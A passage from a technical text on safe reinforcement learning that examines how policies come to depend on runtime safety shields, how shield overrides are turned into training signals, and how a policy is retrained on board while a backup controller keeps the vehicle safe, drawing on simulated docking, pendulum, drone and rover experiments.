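To measure dependence, engineers freeze the policy and run it from the same kinds of starting situation with the shield on and then off:

dependence = success rate with the shield on − success rate with the shield off

Researchers can also measure a policy's dependence on its shield by subtracting its crash rate with the shield from its crash rate without it. They need to compare both crash rates and how often the policy reaches its destination, because a policy may still arrive without the shield while driving dangerously.

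A low crash rate with the shield on doesn't show whether the policy depends on the shield, because a perfect shield would prevent every crash even if the policy proposed full acceleration at every step. The override rate is more informative about the policy, but it can also be misleading. On a 20-minute drive with ten checks a second, a single override is one step in 12,000, yet it may have prevented a fatal collision.

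### 880 agents with and without a shield

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) ran the largest of these early experiments on dependence, reported in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 agents on three simulated tasks, none of which involved cars. In one, the agent had to keep a pendulum within one radian (about 57 degrees) of upright. In the other two, it had to dock a spacecraft, first in two dimensions and then in three. The spacecraft started 100 to 150 metres from its target and had to come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 m/s. Its speed limit tightened as it approached, playing much the same role as a car's braking distance.

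Hamilton and colleagues used PPO, which is on-policy, and soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that also rewards variety in the agent's actions. Some agents trained without a shield, with or without a penalty for breaking a safety limit. Others trained with a shield and either no penalty, a penalty for each override, or the shield's action logged as if the policy had chosen it. The researchers ran each combination with ten random seeds, which fix the chance elements of a training run. They then tested every finished policy 100 times with the shield and 100 times without it.

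These are the results for PPO in two-dimensional docking, with a shield that simulated its backup controller and handed over control at the last moment:

| Training | Docked, shield on | Docked, shield off |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 73% | 27% |
| No shield, penalty for violations | 91% | 93% |
| Shield | 92% | 34% |
| Shield, penalty for overrides | 73% | 46% |
| Shield, its action logged as the policy's | 2% | 0% |

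The policies trained behind the shield without a penalty look dependent on it, dropping from 92% to 34% when it was turned off. But the agents in the first row, which had never trained with a shield, also dropped, from 73% to 27%. They had no penalty for speeding and had evidently learned to approach too fast, so the shield improved their results too. Hamilton and colleagues write that dependence can arise only in agents trained with a shield, but these figures do not support that claim if the on-off comparison is the test.

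The on-off test therefore shows whether engineers can remove the shield. To find out whether shielded training caused the problem, they also need a policy trained without a shield. In the study, once the shield was off, the agents trained with it did slightly better than the plain unshielded agents and far worse than the agents trained with a penalty for violations. Information about the speed limit seems to have mattered more than the shield. This agrees with the study's conclusion that reward design was generally more important than safe exploration.

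An agent can also depend on its shield for safety even if it docks almost as often without it. Agents trained without a penalty, using a different shield whose safe set was fixed in advance, docked in 85% of tests with the shield and 83% without it. But without the shield, they broke a speed limit in about 155 of the 230 steps in an average test.

The study also shows that an engineer who looks only at the override rate could blame the policy for a bad shield. One shield for three-dimensional docking overrode some policies at every step, and the craft docked in only 3% of tests. Without the shield, the same policies docked in 80% of tests.

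### Chance, algorithm and type of shield

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent on the shield, and that whether they do depends on the random seed. They base this on the wide spread of the results, which is weak evidence for docking success. Each test either succeeds or fails, so a success rate of 34% has a standard deviation of 47 percentage points even if all ten agents are equally good. Separate success rates for each seed would show whether the seed matters. If the conclusion is right, the result of testing one policy with the shield off does not apply to another policy from the same training recipe, and engineers have to repeat the test after every retraining.

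Dependence was also more common with PPO than with SAC, and the pendulum is the clearest example. PPO agents trained with the shield's actions logged as their own never let the pendulum fall with the shield on, although the shield overrode them in about 28 of 200 steps. With the shield off, the pendulum fell after 65 steps on average. SAC agents trained the same way kept it up for all 200 steps with or without the shield.

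Hamilton and colleagues attribute the difference to exploration, since PPO stays closer to what its current policy already does. Recording the shield's action as if the policy had chosen it also invalidates PPO's update but not SAC's. The comparison is flawed, though. PPO ran on the pendulum with a discount factor of 0, so it ignored all rewards after the next one. In the docking tasks, where the designers had chosen the rewards with PPO in mind, SAC agents rarely docked at all, so removing the shield could not reduce their success much. Their returns still fell steeply in many cases when the shield was off, so using an off-policy algorithm does not by itself prevent dependence on the shield.

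The type of shield also made a difference. In two-dimensional docking, PPO agents with an override penalty trained behind one of two shields, both with a safe set fixed in advance. Agents whose shield intervened only at the last moment docked in 88% of tests with the shield and 89% without it. Without the shield, they broke a limit about once per test. Agents trained behind a barrier-function shield, which intervened earlier, docked in 93% of tests with the shield and 80% without it, and broke a limit in 153 of 391 steps without it. A last-moment shield lets the agent visit more states, so this result fits the idea that policies lack practice near danger. However, the difference almost disappeared in three-dimensional docking.

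### The argument for a permanent shield

Testing a policy with its shield off measures how it drives in a condition that may never occur. If the shield stays on for the life of the car, the car's designers can treat the policy and the shield as one system and evaluate only how well they drive together.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, give this position a proof. Let Ω* be the largest set of states in which some controller can keep the car safe forever, and call an action safe if every state that could follow it lies in Ω*. A perfect filter φ has two properties:

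φ(s, a) is always safe

φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe

The second property makes the filter least restrictive, meaning that it changes an action only when necessary. The best policy that never takes an unsafe action earns the same return with or without the filter, because the filter changes none of its actions. The best return with the filter is therefore at least as high as that policy's return. It cannot be higher, because the car executes only safe actions with the filter and a safe policy could have chosen the same ones, so the two returns are equal.

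Learning also works as usual, by the same argument Alshiekh and colleagues made for fixed shields. If training produces a policy within ε of the best return possible with the filter in place, the policy and filter together are within ε of the best safe performance.

The theorem applies only to a policy combined with its shield and guarantees nothing about the policy alone. If the two are judged together, wrongly crediting the policy with the shield's braking does no harm. A policy that proposes accelerating towards the van is then as good as one that proposes braking, provided the shield turns both proposals into the same braking.

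Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. A small two-wheel-drive robot either drove to a goal among four pillars or circled quickly inside a square wall. One filter accepted an action only if a simulation showed that a fallback policy could still bring the robot to a safe state. With this filter, the robot had no violations during training across five random seeds, and its final return matched or exceeded that of the same algorithm without a filter. The robot also learned the circling task substantially faster because it spent no time driving into the wall.

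### The premises on a road

The theorem requires that Ω* is not empty and that every training drive starts inside it. To meet these conditions, engineers have to assume, as Wang does, that other drivers obey the traffic rules, because even a car parked on a quiet street cannot avoid a lorry that drives into it. The proof does not cover states with no safe action. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) built a filter for such states that favours the action with the least predicted harm. When pushed hard, their humanoid robot gives up its balance and falls away from a nearby person.

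Ω* must also be the largest set of states that any controller can keep safe, whereas a practical shield uses the recoverable set of one backup controller. A car travelling at 20 m/s that can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s² takes about 1.1 seconds to move 3 metres across. It covers 22 metres of road in that time, but would need 25 metres to stop. If the next lane is free, some states are therefore safe for a car that can swerve but not for one that can only brake. A brake-only shield forbids these states, so a policy trained behind it will not learn to use them, however long it trains.

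The optimality result also requires that the vehicle, its surroundings and the reward follow fixed rules. If engineers update the shield after the brakes wear, as Stolz and colleagues recommend, they also change the environment the policy has adapted to. The result then applies to the new environment, where the old policy may be far from optimal.

The theorem also assumes a perfect filter. Oh and colleagues note that computing the safe set exactly becomes impractical beyond six continuous state dimensions. A car and two neighbours already require nine if each has a position in the plane and a speed. In their own experiments, Oh and colleagues approximated the filter with neural networks. The version that relied only on the network's safety estimate allowed some violations, although fewer than training without a filter. Zhang and colleagues apply the theorem to their own system but state that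 it gives no guarantee for the controller they deploy, because their filter is also an approximation.

The training algorithm must also find a policy close to the best possible one. The theorem does not guarantee this for large neural networks or specify how many drives are enough.

The last premise, that the same filter runs in training and on the road, can fail even if engineers copy the software. A filter that receives exact positions in a simulator and camera estimates on the road can make different decisions in the same situation.

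None of this refutes the proof, which gives designers a good reason to make a shield as permissive as safety allows and to train the policy with the same shield it will have in use. But several of the proof's premises hold only approximately on a public road, so designers cannot take its conclusion for granted there.

### Policies that adapt to a permanent filter

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, extended the argument to contests between two robots. Two four-legged robots each race to the other's end of a 5.2-metre field, and a robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Wu and colleagues first trained a safety filter, then trained the playing policy with the filter on, and kept it on in deployment. The policy received no penalty for overrides and no information about how the filter worked. But an unnecessary override could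 make it lose the match, so it learned tactics that avoided unnecessary overrides. Wu and colleagues call this learning to cooperate with the filter.

They compared this policy with others that had trained without the filter and received it only afterwards. In the symmetric game, adding the filter after training raised the share of matches without a safety violation by up to 22.4 percentage points, but changed win rates by at most 7.4 points. The policy that had trained with the filter won 76.5% of its matches, while the best of the others won 56%. In a second game, with an attacker and a defender, adding the filter late hurt some policies. The win rate of one policy, which had trained in matches that ended at the first violation, fell from 68% to 46% because the filter kept interrupting the movements it had learned.

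Adding a shield can thus hurt a policy's performance, and so can removing one. Some of the dependence measured by a shield-off test may be useful adaptation, such as turning sharply because the filter will steady the robot. Even with the filter on, the policy trained with it violated safety in about one match in ten. All the reported results for this policy come from tests with the filter on, so they do not show how much worse it would have done alone. Results from legged robots on a small field are also weak evidence about traffic.

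### When dependence is harmful

Dependence does little harm if the shield stays on, works almost perfectly, matches the one used in training and seldom causes discomfort or delay. Any one of these conditions can fail in a car.

A car can lose its shield's protection if a sensor fails or if it enters conditions that the shield's model does not cover. Developers may also withdraw the shield in stages to give the policy more authority. Once the shield is gone, the shield-off results describe the car's performance.

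When a shield is imperfect, every unsafe proposal carries some risk. Suppose the shield misses one unsafe proposal in 1,000. If a policy makes one such proposal every 1,000 kilometres, the shield will miss one about every million kilometres, but if a dependent policy makes one every kilometre, the shield will miss one about every 1,000 kilometres. Either policy might have an excellent crash rate in a short test with the shield on. The real risk may be higher than these estimates, because if a camera fails to detect a van, the policy can propose an unsafe action and the shield can miss it for the same reason.

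Replacing a shield can also worsen the performance of a policy that has adapted to the old one. If the new shield brakes earlier, the policy may no longer complete manoeuvres that used to pass every check. If it permits more actions, the policy may enter states in which it has never had to act on its own. Testing the policy with the old shield on and off cannot detect either problem, so engineers also have to test it with the new shield.

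Depending on a shield can make a policy drive worse, even if the shield is perfect and permanent. If the reward counts progress but not comfort, a policy may drive towards the van at 20 m/s and leave the stop to the shield, which brakes at 8 m/s² over 25 metres. A gentle stop at 3 m/s² would take 67 metres, so the policy must begin braking long before the shield detects any danger. After the stop, a policy that keeps proposing to drive straight ahead will trigger the shield at every step and never get past the van. These problems appear in ordinary driving with the shield on, so developers can measure them through harsh braking, journey times and the reward.

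## How overrides become training signals

An override protects the car, but the policy learns from it only after engineers turn it into something a training algorithm can use, such as a reward, a penalty or an action to copy. The policy can learn quite different behavior from the same incident depending on which one they choose.

### Five records of one override

In the earlier example, the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 27.2 metres from the parked van, when the shield overrides coasting and brakes at 8 m/s². After 0.1 seconds, the car is 25.24 metres from the van and has slowed to 19.2 m/s. The reward for progress in this step is 1, and the designers have set a penalty of 50 for an override. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists four ways to record such a step. Phan and colleagues use a fifth, in which a simulator computes where the proposed action would have led.

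| Record | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Coast | 25.24 m, 19.2 m/s | 1 |
| Proposal with penalty | Coast | 25.24 m, 19.2 m/s | −49 |
| Executed action | Brake | 25.24 m, 19.2 m/s | 1 |
| Both | The two rows above | | |
| Simulated proposal | Coast | 25.20 m, 20 m/s | −50 |

The plain proposal credits coasting with the results of the shield's braking. With the penalty, the policy learns that coasting is a bad choice here, but it has to find a better action by trying others. The executed action shows the value of braking, but the algorithm still has to guess the value of coasting. Storing both records lets the algorithm compare the two actions directly in the same state. The simulated proposal shows the danger, a car still at full speed that can no longer stop in time, but it requires a simulator that is accurate for at least one step.

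An on-policy algorithm such as PPO can use only the first two records. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) adds that an off-policy algorithm can also treat the shield as an expert and store the safe action.

### The pendulum comparison

In 2019, Phan and colleagues directly compared two of these options by training policies to balance a simulated inverted pendulum. They trained each policy for one million time steps, using either DDPG, which is off-policy, or trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an on-policy forerunner of PPO.

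In the first version, the backup controller replaced every action that could take the system out of the recoverable set. The algorithm learned from the replacement, and the run continued. In the second version, the algorithm learned from the proposed action with a large penalty. The backup controller then ended the run safely, and its actions never entered the training data.

The researchers tested every finished policy from the same 1,000 random starting states. Each test ended after 500 steps or when the policy first proposed an unrecoverable action. The policies trained on replacement actions proposed one in all 1,000 tests, after about 15 steps on average, while those penalised for such proposals during training never did. With DDPG, the average return was 61.52 for policies trained on replacement actions and 4,596.04 for those trained with penalties. With TRPO, the averages were 112.53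 and 4,603.97. Replacing unrecoverable actions with random recoverable ones also gave low returns, 5.93 for DDPG and 183.36 for TRPO.

Most of the gap in returns comes from differences in run length. Per step, the TRPO policies earned about 7.4 points with replacement actions and 9.2 with penalised proposals. The count of unrecoverable proposals is therefore the more informative result, and it is very clear. However, the two versions differ in more than the penalty, because only one ended the run after an unsafe proposal. Recording replacement actions also invalidates TRPO's update, but that cannot explain why DDPG failed.

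The result does not hold for every algorithm either. Hamilton and colleagues' soft actor-critic agents also learned from the shield's actions, yet they kept the pendulum upright without the shield. The test counted falls, a more lenient standard than counting unrecoverable proposals. The experiments suggest that a policy may learn safe behaviour from replacement actions alone, but engineers should not count on it.

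### How large the penalty should be

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues varied the size of the penalty. They trained PPO to fly a simulated Crazyflie 2.0, a small drone with four rotors, round a figure of eight in five seconds. The policy earned up to 1 point per step for staying close to the planned path, so a perfect flight scored 250. A filter changed unsafe commands by the smallest amount that kept the drone within its limits, and each correction cost

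α‖a_proposed − a_executed‖²

where α is a weight that the designer chooses. Every training flight also started from a state that the filter could keep safe. The researchers then flew the finished policies with and without the filter:

| Penalty weight α | Return with the filter | Return without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

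The penalty weight α hardly matters when the filter is on, which fits the argument by Oh and colleagues that a policy with a permanent filter does not need to propose safe actions itself. Whether the policy can fly at all without the filter depends on α. An engineer who tuned α by the filtered return would choose 1, and the resulting policy would be nearly useless alone. Even the policies with heavy penalties broke some of the drone's limits without the filter, and at α = 10 the unfiltered return had a standard deviation of 50. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore advise against removing the filter, whatever the penalty.

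An ordinary PPO policy trained with no filter and no penalty scored 222.1 alone but only 200.2 once the filter was on, because it had never learned to work with the corrections. The policy trained with the filter and α = 1 also changed its commands less than half as fast. In later flights with a real drone, it scored 316.1 out of 375, compared with 263.5 for a policy trained without a filter or penalty. A policy trained without a filter but with a penalty for breaking limits came close, at 311.7. The filter helped more in simulated training, where drones broke a limit in about 0.2% of steps with it and at least 67% without it. It also made each training step about five times slower to compute.

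The researchers got their best results by basing the penalty on the size of the correction instead of using a fixed penalty. In the van example, coasting at 27.2 metres differs from the shield's command by 8 m/s², so the penalty is 8²α, or 64α. Braking at 7 m/s² also fails the check, but it differs by only 1 m/s², so the penalty is α. The policy can therefore learn from the penalty which way to improve.

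The penalty works as a training signal only if the shield makes the smallest change that keeps the car safe. When the van is 29.2 metres away and the policy proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s², the shield needs to reduce this only to 0.78 m/s², for a penalty of about 1.5α. If a backup controller takes over and brakes at 8 m/s² instead, the penalty for the same proposal is 100α, which mostly reflects how hard the backup controller brakes.

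### Rewards from a barrier function

A control barrier function can grade a proposal without waiting for a crash. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, combine a training-time filter with this extra reward:

min(dh/dt + γh, 0) + exp(−‖a_proposed − a_executed‖²/σ²) − 1

Here h and γ come from the barrier condition described earlier, which is now applied to the proposed action. The first part is zero if the action is permitted and otherwise measures how badly it breaks the condition. The second part lies between −1 and 0 and becomes more negative as the correction gets larger, at a rate set by σ. With the van 29.2 metres away and γ = 3, coasting reduces h at 20 m/s when the limit is 6.6 m/s, so the first part is −13.4. If the filter makes the car brake at 5.4 m/s² and σ is 5 m/s², the second part is about −0.69.

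Yang and colleagues tested the filter and the reward separately in a simulation where a disc had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. These are the success rates in 1,000 random layouts:

| Training | Filter on in the test | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Barrier reward only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | not reported | 51.4% |

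Once the filter was removed, the policy trained with the filter alone performed worse than one trained ordinarily. Nearly all of the policy's ability to work without the filter came from the reward, since adding the filter raised success by less than one percentage point. The gain was larger when the researchers randomly disturbed the disc's motion (91.7% against 87.6%), and the filter also prevented violations during training. This matches the docking experiments described earlier, where information about the limits mattered more than the shield.

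The team also trained a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, which then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with no filter running. Success in 92.7% of layouts still means a failure in about one of every 14, which is too high a rate for a car.

### Copying the correction

A more direct method is to train the policy to output what the shield did. The algorithm then minimises the squared distance between the policy's action and the executed one. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, use a version that they call an anticipation loss:

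E‖μ(s) − T(s, a)‖²

Here μ(s) is the policy's average action in state s, and T(s, a) is the shield's output for the proposed action a. The training objective is PPO's usual objective plus this term. Because the term is separate, an on-policy algorithm can train the policy toward the shield's correction without recording it as an action the policy chose.

Ju and colleagues give two reasons for the loss. Frequent overrides create a mismatch between the actions PPO learns from and those the robot performs. Their shield also relies on a linear approximation that becomes less accurate as corrections get larger, so a policy that stays close to the shield's output makes the shield more reliable.

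In simulation, their four-legged robot coped better with noise and pushes than robots trained with PPO alone or with PPO and a simpler shield. These comparisons test the whole method, so they do not show how much the anticipation loss contributed. The shield was a neural network that predicted whether the robot would stay upright over a fixed period. A period of half a second worked best. With a full second, the shield intervened too often, and a policy that copies such a shield will also be too cautious.

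Phan and colleagues considered using the backup controller's actions as training examples but decided against it because the policy might lose performance by learning to drive like the backup. A policy that copies the shield learns to brake at full force at 27.2 metres, but not to brake gently from 67 metres or to pass the van, because the shield never does either.

### Copying only when the expert is better

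Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, respond to this weakness by copying some corrections more strongly than others. In their method, self-aware guided exploration (SAGE), an expert takes over when predicted risk is too high. The training algorithm multiplies the imitation loss for each takeover step by

ω = exp(Q(s, a_expert) − Q(s, a_policy))

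In the earlier case, the policy selects overtaking and the cautious expert stays behind. If the road is clear and overtaking is worth 2 points more, ω is 0.14 and the correction has little influence. If a lorry is approaching and staying behind is worth 2 points more, ω is 7.4. When the two actions are worth the same, ω is 1.

The weight never reaches zero, so even a poor correction has some effect. It also has no upper limit. A difference of 30 points, as in the earlier lorry example, would give a weight of about ten trillion, so designers must keep the estimated returns on a suitable scale.

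A more serious problem is that the weight depends on value estimates that may be wrong near danger. If the shield has prevented every crash, the network may still overestimate the value of coasting towards the van. The formula then gives too little weight to the correction where the policy most needs to change.

SAGE has two defences against this. It subtracts a predicted-risk term from the estimated values, and it treats any safety violation that does occur as the end of the drive, with a value of −c*. Hu and colleagues choose c* so that no drive ending in a violation can score higher than a safe one. Without the risk term, their formula is

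c* = (r_max − r_min)/(γᴴ(1 − γ)) − r_max/(1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards per step, γ is the discount factor, and H is the greatest number of steps between the point of no return and the violation. For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and H = 40, c* is about 667. That explains why a penalty of 100 had so little effect on the car that hit the van at the fortieth step. But the formula needs violations to work on. Behind a perfect shield there are none, and the risk prediction has to do the job alone.

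### A budget for overrides

A fixed penalty sets the price of an override and leaves the number of overrides open. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, fix the number and let the price vary. Their guardian is a trained expert policy that takes over when it would have been very unlikely to choose the proposed action. Each step under the guardian's control has a cost c of 1, and other steps cost 0. Training then solves this problem:

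maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ C

C is the permitted amount of guardian control in one drive. To handle the limit, the algorithm subtracts a charge from the return:

E[Σ γᵗrₜ] − λ(E[Σ γᵗcₜ] − C)

The multiplier λ is the current penalty for an override. A second value network estimates how many overrides each action will lead to. It learns in the same way as Q, but from overrides instead of rewards. The policy is therefore penalized for expected future overrides as well as the present one.

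The usual way to set λ is to raise it a little after every round of training in which the policy exceeds the limit. The price then keeps rising until the policy complies, and by that time it may be far too high. Peng and colleagues found this highly unstable with soft actor-critic. They replaced it with a PID controller, the standard feedback device that keeps an oven at a set temperature:

λ = K_p × excess + K_i × accumulated excess + K_d × change in excess

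The designer chooses the three constants K. Suppose the limit is 20 overrides per drive, and the average has just fallen from 60 to 50. The excess is 30, its change is −10, and the accumulated excess is, say, 200. With K_p = 0.01, K_i = 0.001 and K_d = 0.01, λ is 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.4. The last term lowers λ because overrides are already falling, which reduces the risk of overshooting.

Like HACO, the method also raises the estimated value of the guardian's action at each takeover and lowers that of the policy's action. This gives the policy a training signal against the overridden action even though no crash followed.

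The budget removes much, but not all, of the incentive to provoke a skilled guardian into overriding. A policy can still use its 20 permitted overrides wherever the guardian would get more reward than the policy. Each override also counts the same, whether it follows from a slight disagreement about steering or narrowly prevents a collision.

### Forecasting overrides

*Beyond Safe Execution* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) presents SOAR-Flow, which combines several of these signals to improve driving policies already trained on recorded drives. The policy outputs a target point up to 10 metres ahead of the car, and a filter moves the point if the car cannot reach it safely. Each record contains the state, the proposed and approved points, an override flag, the reward and the next state. The value networks learn from the approved point because that is the one the car followed, and a separate calibration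 step keeps their estimates stable.

Training moves the policy towards points with higher estimated value on steps where the filter accepted the policy's proposal, and towards the approved point on steps where the filter intervened.

These corrections come in pairs because a SOAR-Flow policy can propose different actions in the same state. It turns random noise into an action, so it may pass an obstacle on the left in one drive and on the right in the next. The record includes the noise behind each proposal, and training feeds that noise back into the policy. A correction to a bad pass on the left therefore applies to that pass, instead of pulling every plan towards an average that could run straight into the obstacle.

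The method also trains a network to forecast overrides. Its output estimates

P = (1 − γ_P) E[ι₀ + γ_P ι₁ + γ_P² ι₂ + …]

where ι is 1 at a step with an override and 0 otherwise, and γ_P is the forecast's own discount factor. P is 0 if the filter never intervenes again and 1 if it intervenes at every step. If γ_P is 0.9 and the only overrides come three and four steps ahead, then

P = 0.1 × (0.9³ + 0.9⁴) = 0.1 × (0.729 + 0.6561) ≈ 0.139

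If a different position now would avoid both overrides, P is 0 for that choice, so the policy can learn to choose it before anything goes wrong. Copying corrections can't teach this, because it applies only to the steps where the filter intervened.

The discount factor γ_P limits how early the warning arrives. To stop gently behind the van, the car has to start braking about two seconds, or 20 steps, before the first override. If the filter intervenes at every step from that override on, P two seconds earlier is 0.12 when γ_P is 0.9, and 0.67 when it is 0.98. A higher value gives an earlier warning, but the network has to predict further ahead, which is harder.

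The training objective adds the correction loss and the forecast, multiplied by a guidance weight λ. After each round, the algorithm updates this weight:

λ_new = λ + η(P̄ − κλ)

P̄ is a running average of the forecast, and η and κ are positive constants. With η = 0.1, κ = 1, λ = 0.5 and P̄ = 0.139, the weight λ falls from 0.5 to 0.464. If the forecast stays at 0.139, λ settles at that value, and if the forecast drops to zero, λ shrinks by a tenth each round. A policy that needs little help therefore becomes freer to follow the task reward, even where that means driving differently from the filter's corrections. The filter stays on and does not become less strict.

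Li and colleagues prove that the guidance loses its influence if the forecast of future overrides goes to zero and certain gradients stay bounded, but they do not prove that the forecast will go to zero. The forecast is also only an estimate. If the network underestimates future overrides, it withdraws the guidance too early, at least until new records correct the estimate.

The researchers' experiments in the MetaDrive simulator support using both parts of the guidance. The filter corrected 0.72% of the complete method's actions, compared with 1.98% without the forecast and 4.98% without the paired corrections.

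### A car that stops moving

Any training signal that penalizes overrides can make standing still the better option. Suppose crossing a junction earns 100 points and leads to three overrides on average. With a penalty of 20 points per override, crossing nets 40 points. With a penalty of 50, it nets −50, so a policy that scores zero by waiting will learn to wait. The car in the HACO experiments that never left its starting point had learned something similar.

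One remedy is to penalize waiting. Phan and colleagues trained a simulated rover that lost 20,000 points for proposing an unrecoverable action. At each step it also lost 1 point, plus 20 for every metre between it and its target. The rover therefore lost about as many points by standing five metres away for 198 steps as it did from one override.

Adjustable weights can also get a stationary car moving again. A stationary car causes no overrides, so the weight λ falls in both EGPO and SOAR-Flow, and the reward for progress regains its influence. The car may then start driving badly again, which raises λ. The PID controller is meant to dampen such swings.

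A similar problem arises in imitation learning if a backup controller stops the car behind the van and holds it there, because every further step adds an example of standing still. SAGE's weighting can reduce the influence of these examples, provided the value network has learned that driving round the van is better.

### Driving along the edge

A penalty for overrides is zero for any action the shield permits, however narrowly. A policy rewarded for speed can therefore learn to coast until the van is 27.2 metres away and then brake at full force by itself. Its override rate is zero, but the passengers get the same violent stop as before, with 20 centimetres to spare.

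Copying the nearest safe action can make this worse, because that action usually lies exactly on the boundary. A barrier reward moves the boundary further from the van but leaves the incentive in place. Designers could also train with a stricter boundary than the shield enforces on the road, so that a small policy error does not trigger an override. However, to get a comfortable stop, they have to include comfort in the reward, because the shield's record contains no information about it.

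### Blaming the wrong decision

The policy often goes wrong before the step at which the shield intervenes. When the car reaches 27.2 metres at full speed, full braking is the only proposal that avoids a penalty. The mistake was continuing to coast a second or two earlier, while every check still passed.

Value estimates can carry the penalty back to that mistake, but they also carry it to the decisions in between. If the policy began to brake at 35 metres, too gently and too late, the override that follows also lowers the estimated value of braking there. The algorithm needs data from other drives, in which the car braked harder or not at all, to learn that braking was right and only the timing or force was wrong. A forecast like SOAR-Flow's has the same problem, although it helps by comparing the actions available at the earlier step.

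Ju and colleagues deal with a related uncertainty when they train their safety network. They label a state as unsafe if the robot fails within the prediction period, but they give the label less weight when the failure comes later, because the link between the state and the failure is less certain.

Some overrides happen even though the policy made no earlier mistake. When another driver cuts in and the shield brakes, a penalty still lowers the value of whatever the policy was doing, such as driving at a normal speed in the middle lane. After enough of these penalties, the policy may learn to avoid busy lanes or leave very large gaps. Similarly, if a sensor reports an obstacle that isn't there, the penalty teaches the policy to brake for it. Engineers who retrain from logged overrides can check for such cases first and remove the penalty, but there is no time for this check when an algorithm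 updates the policy while the car is driving.

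## Retraining the policy while the vehicle stays protected

The Neural Simplex Architecture updates the policy on board, while the backup controller drives and the policy runs in shadow mode.

### One takeover, step by step

Suppose the shield has just overridden coasting 27.2 metres from the parked van, and the backup controller has braked for one step. The car is now 25.24 metres from the van at 19.2 m/s. As long as the backup controller drives, the procedure of Phan and colleagues repeats these steps every tenth of a second:

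1. The learned policy receives the car's real state and proposes a command, here to coast again. The software adds a little random noise to the proposal.
2. The backup controller brakes, whatever the proposal was.
3. A one-step model computes where the proposal would have led. Coasting would have put the car 23.32 metres from the van, still at 19.2 m/s.
4. The software scores the proposal. Stopping from that state takes 25.04 metres including the margin, so this one gets the large penalty for unrecoverable actions. A recoverable proposal would get the ordinary driving reward.
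5. The real state, the proposal, the predicted next state and the score enter the replay buffer as one sample.
6. The training algorithm (DDPG in these experiments) draws a batch from the buffer and updates the network.

The proposal that caused the takeover enters the buffer in the same way. When the return condition holds, the updates stop and the newest version of the network drives. If θₜ stands for the network's weights at step t, the rule is

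θₜ = RL(θₜ₋₁, sample) while the backup controller drives

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ while the learned policy drives

The policy therefore never changes while it is in control. A bad update can make it output worse commands once it regains control, but the shield checks those commands as strictly as before.

### Old samples, noise and timing

Phan and colleagues tried several variants of this procedure, including starting with an empty buffer and keeping the one from the policy's initial training. Keeping it worked better because updates could begin at once and new samples replaced the old ones gradually, which made the policy change more steadily.

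A DDPG policy always gives the same command in the same state. Adding noise puts slightly harder and slightly softer braking in the buffer as well, so the algorithm can compare them. Phan and colleagues never added noise to a command that the vehicle executed, since that would have made it drive worse.

They also compared collecting samples only during takeovers with collecting them at every step, including steps when the policy drives. Updates happened only during takeovers in both cases. Collecting at every step helped more, which they attribute to the greater variety of samples. They give no figures for these comparisons, so it is hard to tell how much each choice contributed.

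### 10,000 rover runs

Phan and colleagues' main test used a simulated rover, a disc 20 centimetres across with a top speed of 0.8 m/s and 32 distance sensors. The rover had to reach a target among 12 round obstacles. Initial training took five million steps and left one million samples in the buffer. They then ran the rover 10,000 times from random starting positions, with the shield and retraining switched on. The backup controller took over in 456 of these runs and drove for a total of 70,974 steps, so the network received about 71,000 updates.

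To measure progress, the researchers tested several versions of the policy without the shield, each from the same 1,000 starting positions. A test run ended when the rover reached the target, when the policy proposed an action that the shield would have overridden, or after 500 steps. For comparison, they also continued the initial training without the retraining procedure.

| Version of the policy | Runs ending in an override | Timeouts | Targets reached | Average return |
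|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training only | 100 | 35 | 865 | −9,137 |
| 20,000 retraining updates | 79 | 49 | 872 | −9,969 |
| 50,000 retraining updates | 43 | 50 | 907 | −5,315 |
| 71,000 retraining updates | 8 | 22 | 970 | −684 |
| 71,000 more ordinary updates | 108 | 224 | 668 | −12,448 |
| 1 million more ordinary updates | 108 | 78 | 814 | −9,485 |
| 3 million more ordinary updates | 78 | 43 | 879 | −3,320 |

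The final policy is clearly better than the one the rover started with, but it did not improve steadily. After 20,000 updates the average return was worse than at the start, and timeouts rose from 35 to 50 before they fell to 22. These figures do not quite support Phan and colleagues' statement that performance increased with the number of updates.

The reward function may explain this. A rover stuck five metres from its target until the timeout loses about two and a half times the penalty for an override, so a few more stuck rovers can outweigh a larger number of avoided overrides. Stopping the retraining at that point would have produced a safer policy with a lower return.

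Ordinary training did much worse for the same number of updates. Phan and colleagues explain that ordinary training starts each run in a random place, while retraining concentrates on states near the shield's boundary, where the policy makes its mistakes. Counting updates favours retraining somewhat, because the rover collected samples at every step, and 10,000 runs of roughly 140 steps yield about 1.4 million new samples. A comparison with one million ordinary updates is probably fairer, and retraining still does much better.

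The bigger reservation is that the obstacles were in the same places during the initial training, the retraining and the tests. The policy may have learned to get around these 12 obstacles without getting better at avoiding obstacles in general. Phan and colleagues mention that the policy performed reasonably well with randomly placed obstacles before retraining, but they report no such test after it. The figures also come from a single network retrained once.

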